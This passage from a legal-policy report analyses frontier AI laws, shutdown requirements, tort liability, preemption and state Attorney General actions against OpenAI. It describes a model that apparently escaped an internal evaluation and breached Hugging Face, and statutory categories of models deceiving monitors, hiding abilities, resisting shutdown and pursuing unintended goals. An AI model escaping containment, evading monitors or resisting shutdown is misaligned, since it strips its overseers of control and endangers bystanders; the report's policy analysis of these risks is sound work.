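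None of these laws requires a model to reach a given level of safety, names a test that a developer must run, or requires a shutdown capability. A framework has to describe how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and what it does if so, but the company sets the threshold and chooses the safeguards.

A large developer cannot operate a frontier model in New York without an ownership statement, which lists names, addresses and contacts. Unlike a safety license, the statement cannot be refused because a model is unsafe. New York's new office can make rules, which may in time require developers to report more.

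The duty to comply with the framework is the strongest part of these laws because it makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but it also rewards developers for making vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that before each release, 30 biology students will try to plan a weapon with the model's help, and that it will withhold the model if they do much better than students using a search engine. A rival promises to "evaluate biological risk using appropriate methods". If both skip the student trial, the first has broken the law, while the rival can say that it considered a less demanding method appropriate.

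SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring a protocol that outsiders could check. New York's requirement for detail should help a little. Illinois's auditors might help more, since they must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. They cannot have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the result. But if a company faithfully followed a weak framework, the auditor would have to report that it had complied.

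A developer can also lower the standards in its framework, since none of the three laws forbids it. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so the public can see that it has done so.

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His position fits the economic case for making developers share what they know. But it is a position on where to start, and it does little to reassure people who think a catastrophe could happen within a few years.

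### What the state laws leave out

The three laws define catastrophic risk almost identically, as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

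The hospital attack meets neither part of this definition, because one patient was seriously injured and most of the $1 billion was lost business. The attack would fall outside the definition even if it had killed a thousand people, as long as the attacker directed the model throughout. The laws cover human criminals who get help with weapons of mass destruction but not those who get help with hacking, whereas SB 1047 covered both.

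The gap also affects reporting, since the developer in the hospital case would probably not have to tell any of the three states about the attack. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that escaped without deceiving anyone, spent a weekend inside a bank's network and injured nobody could therefore go unreported. SB 1047 would have required developers to report unrequested model behavior that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

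Narrow definitions have advantages. If every strange action by a model were reportable, a small state office could receive thousands of reports and miss the important ones. Companies can also apply a test based on deaths more easily than one based on increased risk. But testing and early warning are supposed to prevent deaths, and after a death, victims would have a tort claim anyway.

The state laws are stronger on internal use. A large developer must assess the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary. A bystander could hardly learn about these risks through tort law, because the model has no outside customers.

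### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the three American states. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice details how to meet them. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk, but it requires providers to mitigate risk, not just describe their approach to mitigation. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is close to ordering the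 provider to stop selling it in Europe. The Act does not specifically require developers to build and maintain a way of shutting a model down.

### Shutdown capability

Testing helps a developer decide whether to release a model. Being able to shut the model down matters when the tests were wrong, or when it does damage before the developer decides to release it.

SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Its protocol had to describe when it would do so, and the developer had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, a hospital that relied on the model to schedule surgery might be safer if the model were withdrawn gradually.

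A shutdown duty makes a company prepare to stop every running copy of a model. A company that runs its models on its own servers can already turn them off, and stopping one account takes seconds. But finding and stopping every copy might take hours without preparation, because frontier models can run in several data centers at once, with thousands of agents working on different tasks. Some agents may be working inside customers' systems, and others may be helping to train the next model.

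Some critics feared that a shutdown requirement would make it illegal to publish a model's weights, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. The California Legislature responded by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled. A developer could therefore publish the weights and still comply, as long as it could shut down its own copies.

The compromise exempts the copies that are hardest to stop. Requiring developers to shut down those copies would have been pointless because they couldn't do it, but lawmakers could have banned the release of dangerous models that nobody could shut down. SB 1047 did so only indirectly, by banning the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer planning to publish a model's weights would have had to consider that it could never take them back. The bill also required operators of large computing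 clusters to be able to shut down the machines of customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. That might have stopped a downloaded model running on a huge rented cluster, but not one running on a criminal's own servers.

A fine-tuned copy counted as a version of the original model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the clause excluded a copy stripped of its safeguards for $500, which may be the most likely kind of misuse. This was probably a drafting mistake. The protocol still had to address the risks of later modifications, so a developer could not have ignored them entirely.

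### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal shutdown bill on July 23, 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach became public. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer AI to others through a hosted service or similar means, if the AI cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

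The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. The agency would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Milder steps would be useful because a company that can only shut everything down may wait too long to act.

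The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser step after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
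- it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

The company would have to obey the order while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would normally get an answer within five days. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Violations in general, including failure to maintain the capability, would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an order would carry one of up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would take in about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so either penalty could exceed its daily AI revenue.

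The hospital attack would meet the economic threshold, because the bill covers more than property damage. An order would come too late for the patient, but it could stop the next attack if the developer had refused to act.

The bill has weaknesses as a safeguard against a catastrophe. The Secretary can give orders only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Evidence that a model was about to escape would not be enough unless the model had already deceived a monitor or done something else on the bill's list. The agency must consider requiring companies to be able to act on a credible risk, but the Secretary could not yet order them to act on it. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention training, so it is unclear whether "shut down" would cover a model still in training. A company that only published its model's weights would probably fall outside the bill.

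The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers need that exception because they deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests and should be able to do so without risking a shutdown order. But the Hugging Face breach began in an internal evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exception ended when the model escaped that environment. OpenAI could reply that the breach was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could fix this by limiting the exception to behavior that stays inside the test.

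In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, says no law guarantees that companies can shut down a model that is out of control. None of the three state laws does, but the federal government already has some power to force a shutdown. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models after researchers found a way around the safeguards of one of them. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users until the department lifted the controls later that month.

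The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. It also shows the drawback of using export controls for this, since Americans lost access under a rule that did not apply to them. The episode tested only the ability to cut off customers, which is easier than stopping a model that is resisting its developer or running somewhere the developer has not noticed.

### Whether negligence law already requires it

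No court has decided whether a frontier developer must be able to shut down its models. The patient's lawyers would have a good argument under the Hand formula that it must, because the ability to shut down a hosted model costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.

Suppose AI agents that run equipment in a chain of factories start damaging the machines at 9 a.m., causing $40 million in losses an hour. The developer notices at 9:45 but has no central control, so its engineers take until 4 p.m. to find and stop every agent. With a central control system, they could have finished by 10. The lack of one would account for six hours of damage, or $240 million. If the chance of such an accident was 1 in 100 a year, the system would have prevented $2.4 million of expected harm a year. If it cost $1 million a year, the developer was negligent not to have it.

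The factory owners could not use this argument to recover the first $40 million, because the damage before 10 would have happened anyway. Causation would be even harder to prove in the hospital case. The developer was not watching accounts for attacks, so even a perfect shutdown system might have sat unused while the malware spread. A shutdown capability prevents harm only if somebody notices the problem and has the authority to act, so a statute that requires the capability but no monitoring would prevent less harm than it seems to.

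Negligence law offers almost no remedy before harm occurs. If the factory owners learned in advance that the developer could not stop its agents, they would have no claim for damages. As customers, they could insist on a shutdown clause in their contract and perhaps sue if the developer broke it. Someone without a contract would need an injunction. Unlike the woman in the stalking case, a person who feared an unknown failure could not point to a specific threat, and probably would not know that the developer lacked a shutdown system.

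The nonprofits are trying to get around this problem by suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. If the suit fails, private parties will have little chance under American law of making developers have a shutdown capability before an accident. Even a quick court order to stop a model is useful only if the developer can shut the model down.

A shutdown requirement shows what legislation can add better than the general duty of reasonable care does. An inspector can check a shutdown system by asking the developer to use it, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe or waiting for one.

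### Proposals in Congress

On the same day as the shutdown bill, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House, with Trahan as an original sponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would require model reports, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. The act is close to a national version of the Illinois law, and its sponsors wanted uniform rules to replace differing state laws.

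The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in this approach, since a company can publish a framework and pass an audit while its test environment has a security hole. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models and have the committee take up the bill in September. Containment means keeping a model inside the computers where its developer is testing it. If it works, nobody needs a shutdown to protect outsiders, so the two duties would complement each other.

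The Senate negotiators, led by Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were considering a stronger measure. The duty of care in their draft adds little to what developers already owe the public under negligence law. It might even require less, because a company could meet it by designing a model with the goal of preventing catastrophe, even if it pursued that goal badly.

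The powers under discussion would have changed much more. If the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable steps, the developer would have to justify its precautions before release, whereas in a negligence suit the injured person has to show afterward that they were inadequate. The negotiators also discussed letting the government block a release, which would require an official to estimate the same small probabilities that make the Hand formula so uncertain for catastrophes. A jury has the same difficulty, but it decides after an accident, and its mistakes cost money. An official's mistake could keep a useful medical model off the market for months or allow a disaster.

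No state law gives an official that power, which comes close to the approval process that Sacks opposed. It is the only proposal here that would let the government stop the release of a model it considers too dangerous without first going to court or waiting for an incident.

Everett and Gold reported on September 29 that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would have to reintroduce them.

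## How a statute can strengthen, weaken or replace tort claims

A statute that requires testing can also change what happens when an injured person sues. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that 30 biology students will try to plan a weapon with each new model before release. The developer skips this test for one model, which breaks the state law requiring it to follow its framework. A man then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people, and the widow of one of them sues the developer for negligence. The skipped test could settle much of her case, help it a little or make no difference, depending on how the court connects the statute to her claim.

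### Five ways to treat one skipped test

Negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety statute is itself negligent, helps the widow most. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man had driven his buggy at night without the lights the law required. New York's highest court held that he was negligent and that jurors had no power to excuse him. The widow would not need to argue about the Hand formula, but she would still have to prove causation.

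The rule applies only if the statute was meant to prevent this kind of harm and to protect people like the plaintiff. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had not installed the livestock pens the law required, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The plaintiff lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading among the animals. The widow meets this condition because the state laws are aimed at biological weapons, but the patient in the hospital attack does not, because it falls outside the laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

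Some courts treat a violation only as evidence of negligence, which the jury weighs with the rest. Illinois courts generally take this approach. Under California's Evidence Code, a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. The developer might prove, for example, that it had used professional virologists and a harder test instead of the students. New York courts treat a violation of a state statute as negligence per se, but a violation of an agency's rules only as evidence of negligence. A plaintiff there would therefore gain less from the breach of a testing requirement issued by the state's new AI office than from the breach of one in the statute itself.

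A developer can also defend itself by showing that it obeyed a statute. The widow's defendant cannot do this for the test it skipped. But suppose the killer had used a model from a rival that ran every test in its framework but ignored a suspicious account. Courts generally treat a safety statute as a minimum, so the jury could count the rival's compliance in its favor and still find it careless for ignoring the account.

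A safe harbor would end the case against the rival before a jury heard about the account. The developer that skipped the trial would get no protection unless legislators had written the conditions loosely. For almost three decades, Michigan gave drug companies this kind of protection if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and its label, unless the company had lied to the agency or bribed its officials.

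Preemption could defeat the widow's claim even though the developer broke the law. If Congress replaced state tort claims with federal penalties, the government could penalize the developer for skipping the trial while she recovered nothing.

### Savings clauses and private suits

SB 1047 and the three state laws all include a savings clause, worded almost identically, that preserves other legal claims. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, the new duties are "cumulative" with existing ones and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer that follows its framework therefore has no safe harbor in any of the three states, and the widow can sue.

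It is less certain whether she can use the violation to prove negligence. The New York and Illinois legislatures both added that their laws create no private right of action, so nobody can sue merely because a developer broke the statute. California's law has no such provision, although only the Attorney General can collect its civil penalties. A developer could argue that negligence per se would allow the private lawsuits that legislators meant to prevent. The widow could reply that her claim is for negligence, which existed long before the statute, and that the statute only helps to define reasonable care. Courts have split over similar arguments, but hers fits the savings clauses better.

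The plaintiff faces another difficulty because these laws are mostly about disclosure. California's legislators wrote that they intended to create more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". A judge could conclude that the standard of care has to come from outside the statute. Her best answer is that the developer must also comply with its framework, which governs what it does as well as what it publishes. Breaking a promise in the framework was once only evidence of carelessness. It now also violates a statute, but this helps victims only if the promise was specific.

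| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private suits for breaking the statute | No express bar | No express bar | No private right of action | No private right of action |
| What the developer must keep | Test results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | The unredacted text of published documents, for five years | The same as California | The same, plus full audit reports |
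| What is exempt from public records requests | Protocols and audit reports sent to the Attorney General | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same as California | The same, plus unredacted audits and auditors' notes |

The California Legislature had also tried to stop developers from avoiding liability under SB 1047. The bill would have voided contract terms that waived liability for violations or shifted it to customers in exchange for access to a model. In cases under the bill, courts would have had to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to limit liability unreasonably and this would frustrate recovery. A commenter on the newsletter Hyperdimensional noted that oil tanker companies often set up a separate corporation for each ship so that there is nobody worth suing. A developer could similarly put its riskiest model in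 a subsidiary with few assets. None of the three enacted laws deals with this.

New York's law expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so in the widow's case, the developer could still blame the man who made the pathogen.

### What a plaintiff can get hold of

The published documents may be most useful at the start of a lawsuit, when a plaintiff has to allege enough facts to avoid dismissal. The widow could compare the framework, in which the developer promises a student trial, with the report on the new model, in which the developer has to summarize its risk assessments. If the report mentioned no trial, she would have grounds to allege a violation before seeing any internal documents.

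Incident reports are harder to get. All three states exempt them from public records laws, so a journalist or a victim's lawyer cannot demand them from the state. The exemption is not a privilege against discovery, though, and nothing in the three laws stops the widow from demanding the developer's own copy once her case is under way. A judge might order her lawyers to keep it confidential. She would have more trouble learning that the report existed. California's emergency services office must produce a yearly summary of incidents starting on January 1, 2027, but without identifying the companies.

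The enacted laws also don't require developers to keep all their test results. SB 1047 would have made developers keep them for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward. Under the three state laws, a developer must keep whatever it redacted from a published document, but has no general duty to keep raw results it never put in one. Ordinary law requires a company to preserve evidence only once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so the developer might have deleted the results by the time an outbreak occurs.

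### Candor and confidentiality

Ramakrishnan warns that records which help victims also give developers a reason not to look for danger. Removing whatever they found would protect developers in court, but they can rarely remove a danger completely, so even a careful developer's files will contain risks that it knew about and accepted. Suppose the student trial shows that 12 of the 30 students made serious progress toward a weapon, and that only 2 do after the developer adds safeguards. If the developer then releases the model and the case goes to court, its lawyers will stress the fall from 12 to 2, while the widow's lawyers will stress that the company knew about the remaining 2.

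Lawmakers have dealt with similar conflicts by protecting some records from use in court. Federal law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, although they can use its investigators' factual findings. A 2005 law protects the analyses of errors that hospitals send to patient safety organizations, but not the patient's own medical records. Both rules encourage people to be frank about causes while still letting victims use the facts in court.

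An AI statute could do the same by protecting a developer's report to the state and its internal analysis of what went wrong, while leaving account logs and test results open to plaintiffs. Developers would probably report incidents more honestly. The rule would do much less to encourage them to run tests they would otherwise skip, because plaintiffs could still use damaging results against them. Protecting test results as well would remove that fear, but it would also take away the widow's best evidence, and a developer might label ordinary engineering documents as safety tests to keep them out of court.

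A narrower rule would let plaintiffs use voluntary test results to prove negligence but not to justify punitive damages. This would reduce the liability that developers risk by testing, without keeping the results out of court. Requiring the tests is more direct, but the state laws do this only for tests that a developer has promised to run, so Ramakrishnan's worry still applies to other tests.

### Ball's exchange

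*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting frontier developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models if a private body certifies that they meet a heightened standard of care. The government would authorize and oversee several of these bodies, each with its own standards, and developers could choose whether to join one.

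Dean Ball, who wrote the paper as a fellow at Fathom and two other policy organizations, thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing private bodies could try different methods and learn which ones work. They would also oversee the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Ball prefers this to thresholds based on computing power, many of which missed the first reasoning models even though those models were clearly at the frontier.

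The protection would cover tort claims but not claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes, and the scheme would exclude self-driving cars, robots and drones. A developer would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Because the scheme concerns misuse by customers, it would not cover harm caused by an agent that escaped during an internal test.

It would cover the hospital attack, however. If the developer had been certified and merely careless, the patient would have no claim against it. She could sue the attacker, but nobody knows who he is. Two commenters had raised this problem in a debate on Ball's Hyperdimensional, responding to an earlier post that relied heavily on contracts to allocate liability. They pointed out that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer, and that the user who caused the harm may have no money.

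One of them also objected to making compliance with industry standards a complete defense when interested companies write the standards. The same commenter thought a version with public oversight looked much better, and Ball's later paper includes such oversight. But the private certifiers would still compete for developers' business. Credit rating agencies were in a similar position before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to bad securities whose issuers were paying them. Ball's paper includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business, but how well these work would depend on how willing the government was to discipline a lenient certifier.

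Ball replied to the commenters that random judges and juries should not decide highly technical matters, and that a large body of research casts doubt on whether tort liability makes companies safer. The research is more mixed than that. Studies of cars and vaccines support his doubt, but Alberini and Austin's work on chemical spills suggests that liability can make companies safer.

Protecting developers from tort claims in return for voluntary certification makes most sense for disasters so large that liability would deter them only weakly. It makes less sense for harms such as an attack on a hospital, where a large developer could easily pay the damages. Legislators could instead treat certification as strong evidence of care but let a jury decide otherwise, though developers would then have less reason to seek it.

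### The dispute over a liability shield

Ball's proposal would at least give the public outside oversight in return for immunity. In September 2026 Bessent accused AI companies of warning of a 10 percent chance of extinction and then asking the government to take the liability "off of our hands". "And we will not do that," he said. According to Pringle, Bessent called a liability shield good business for the companies and bad business for the American people.

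His remarks do not make clear what the companies had asked for. Full immunity would be very different from a defense for developers that met a strict federal standard. Refusing full immunity is easy to justify, but that does not rebut the case for such a defense. It is also not a reason to oppose a testing statute with a savings clause, which would not shield anyone from tort claims.

An earlier proposal, Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention. Tolomia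 (2026) reported in April, in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, that OpenAI supported the bill.

To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarizing its test results. Several details made this easy:

- The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and the developer chose all of them.
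- A developer that stopped monitoring accounts after release could keep the protection, because it had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release".
- A developer could skip the protocol and report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.
- A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

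If 40 serious injuries had accompanied the 60 deaths, the widow's defendant would probably have lost the protection because it broke its own protocol. If the protocol had never mentioned a student trial, the widow would have had to prove recklessness. The threshold also produced an odd result, because a careless developer that met the conditions could owe less for causing more deaths. If a court valued each death at $10 million and there were no other serious injuries, the developer could owe $990 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100.

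The largest developers could pay damages of $1 billion or even $10 billion, so the bill would have removed an incentive that still worked at that scale, even if liability deters catastrophes only weakly. The public would have received very little in return, since the bill required no audit and set no minimum standard of safety.

Illinois's SB3444 never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026). In July, Illinois adopted a different law that requires audits and preserves tort claims.

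### Drugs, catheters and airbags

State legislators can change their own state's tort law, but only federal law can displace tort claims across the country. Congress can preempt state claims expressly, by barring states from imposing certain requirements. Federal law can also preempt them by implication, if a company could not obey both federal and state law, or if a state claim would obstruct what Congress or a federal agency was trying to achieve.

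*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) is an example of express preemption. A balloon catheter burst in a man's artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had approved the device before sale after a detailed review, and federal law barred states from adding to its requirements. The Supreme Court held that a jury verdict would add to those requirements, so the claims failed. The Court still allowed claims that a company had broken the federal requirements. Even under a similar clause, the widow might be able to sue over a failure to carry out a test that federal law required.

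A savings clause does not always protect a lawsuit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman who was seriously injured when her 1987 Accord hit a tree claimed that Honda had been negligent not to install an airbag. The savings clause in the federal car safety statute preserved common-law liability even for companies that met federal standards, but the Supreme Court ruled against her, five to four. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices and phase them in gradually, and the majority held that a state-law duty to install airbags in every car would have obstructed that plan.

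The plaintiff won in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), where a musician lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out the method. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that it could not obey both the agency and a jury that demanded a stronger warning. The Supreme Court disagreed because federal rules allowed the company to strengthen the warning without waiting for approval. The Court saw federal drug regulation as a minimum to which state tort law could add.

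The difference between *Geier* and *Wyeth* is likely to matter for AI. A federal rule that sets a minimum standard usually allows lawsuits, while a deliberate federal decision to give companies a choice may block them.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 would combine federal duties with preemption. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comments on the draft before the two formally introduced a bill. The draft would require large developers to publish frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would also create requirements for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification organizations.

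For three years, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. An accompanying document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state Attorneys General enforcing the federal standards. Roll Call points out that the draft itself does not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

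The draft's express terms would leave common-law claims in place. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that Section 121 would not preempt common-law remedies, generally applicable state laws, or rules on the deployment, distribution or use of AI. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, likewise concludes that common-law claims over AI deployment would remain largely intact.

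Under *Geier*, a developer could still argue, despite these exceptions, that Congress deliberately let companies choose their own tests and that a jury may not punish that choice. The argument looks weak. The draft would require developers to describe their precautions, and they could take more of them, just as Wyeth could have strengthened the warning on its label. The Supreme Court has also read *Geier* narrowly. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a suit over a lap-only seat belt even though federal rules had let carmakers choose between belts, because preserving that choice was not an important federal aim.

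But the widow could no longer rely on a violation of SB 53 to prove negligence, because the state frontier laws would be suspended. She might be able to use a violation of the federal framework requirement instead, since state courts sometimes borrow their standard of care from federal statutes.

The draft would threaten new state liability statutes more than existing claims. For example, the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm covers both the development and the release of frontier models, and it would be neither common law nor a generally applicable statute. A court might block the part about development but not the part about release, so somebody hurt by a model that escaped during training could have less legal recourse than somebody hurt by a released model. If a state judge adopted the same rule through ordinary case law, the exception for common-law remedies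 should protect it.

Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the present minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". That is a fair description of what it would do to state safety statutes, but not to negligence suits. Trahan seems to want more than to preserve existing claims, since Law360 reported that her October draft was meant to make it easier for injured people to sue.

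Preemption would be a greater danger under the stronger measure that Senate negotiators discussed, which would let the government block a release. Sacks has complained about an approval process that supersedes product liability, and *Riegel* is a precedent for that result. A developer whose model had passed a detailed federal review would argue that no jury could second-guess the decision. Congress could prevent preemption by preserving tort claims in the statute, and *Geier* is a reason to also state explicitly that federal approval does not displace those claims by implication.

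## What an Attorney General could do

The savings clauses in the three state laws protect public powers as well as private claims. Long before any state regulated frontier AI, Attorneys General could sue companies that deceived customers or endangered the public. In 2026 they began using those powers against OpenAI.

### Powers that need no AI statute

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices. California's Unfair Competition Law, the basis of the nonprofits' suit, also covers unlawful and unfair practices. Unlike the nonprofits, the Attorney General doesn't have to show a loss of money or property. If a developer falsely says it tests every model in a sealed environment, the state only has to prove that the claim was likely to mislead people. A judge can order the company to stop, return money it gained and pay a penalty for each violation. The law also applies to a company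 that "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, so the state can sue before an accident.

A deception claim requires a statement, however, so it is hard to bring against a developer that promises nothing specific about its testing. The state could instead argue that careless testing is unfair, but a judge might then weigh the dangers against the benefits, which raises the same uncertainty as the Hand formula.

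A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as clean air or a passable road. The usual remedy is abatement, or removing the danger or paying for its removal. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order that made three companies pay to clean up lead paint in older houses, because they had promoted the paint for homes while knowing it was toxic. Many of the residents had not been poisoned, so the order prevented future injuries. But the paint was already on the walls, and judges want strong evidence before they act against a hazard that a state only expects.

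State courts also disagree about how far nuisance law extends. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. A developer would cite that decision if a state sued over a model's release. The decision would help less if the state sued over testing on the developer's own computers, because that looks more like a factory leaking fumes onto its neighbors.

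A state can also sue on behalf of its residents, under a power called *parens patriae*. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the US Supreme Court let Georgia seek an injunction against two smelters across the border whose sulfur fumes were killing its forests and crops. The state must be protecting the general well-being of its population, not just a few people who could sue for themselves. States mostly win injunctions this way, because they usually need a statute to collect damages for residents' individual injuries.

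An Attorney General's most useful power for AI may be the subpoena, which the office can issue before filing any lawsuit. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that a government agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. A state could therefore find out that a developer had skipped its biological weapons test even if no harm had resulted, provided that the office asked about the test and the company answered honestly.

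California has one further power over OpenAI that no state has over Google or Meta, because Attorneys General supervise charities and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. KQED notes that OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. In October 2025, he and Delaware's Attorney General obtained terms that include a safety committee that can halt the release of a model.

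### The state actions of 2026

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | Sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| August 3 | Iowa and 14 other states | Wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach |
| August 24 | Alabama | Announced a subpoena to OpenAI |
| October 14 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | Filed eight separate suits against OpenAI |
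| November 16 | California | Sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company |

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman combines almost every available legal theory. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. It also wants Altman to pay personally, which might deter executives who expect the company to cover any judgment.

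Attorneys general can press a developer to change its practices without going to court. In the August letter, the coalition accused OpenAI of having no reasonable controls over the model that broke into Hugging Face, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the states also told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack. The letter had no legal force, so OpenAI could have ignored it. A subpoena is harder to ignore, and Alabama used one to find out whether the company had broken the state's consumer protection law.

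The eight suits of October 14 are mostly about ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. But Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also seek limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would be close to a licensing rule imposed by a judge. The states are unlikely to win one in these cases, because an injunction has to fit the violation, and misleading parents about a chatbot has little to do with how a company automates its research.

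These suits could still cost OpenAI a great deal. The states are using the approach that won $942 million from Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that Meta had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Such sums could deter even a large company, although the Meta cases concerned harm that had already happened to many children.

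### California's suit over the Hugging Face breach

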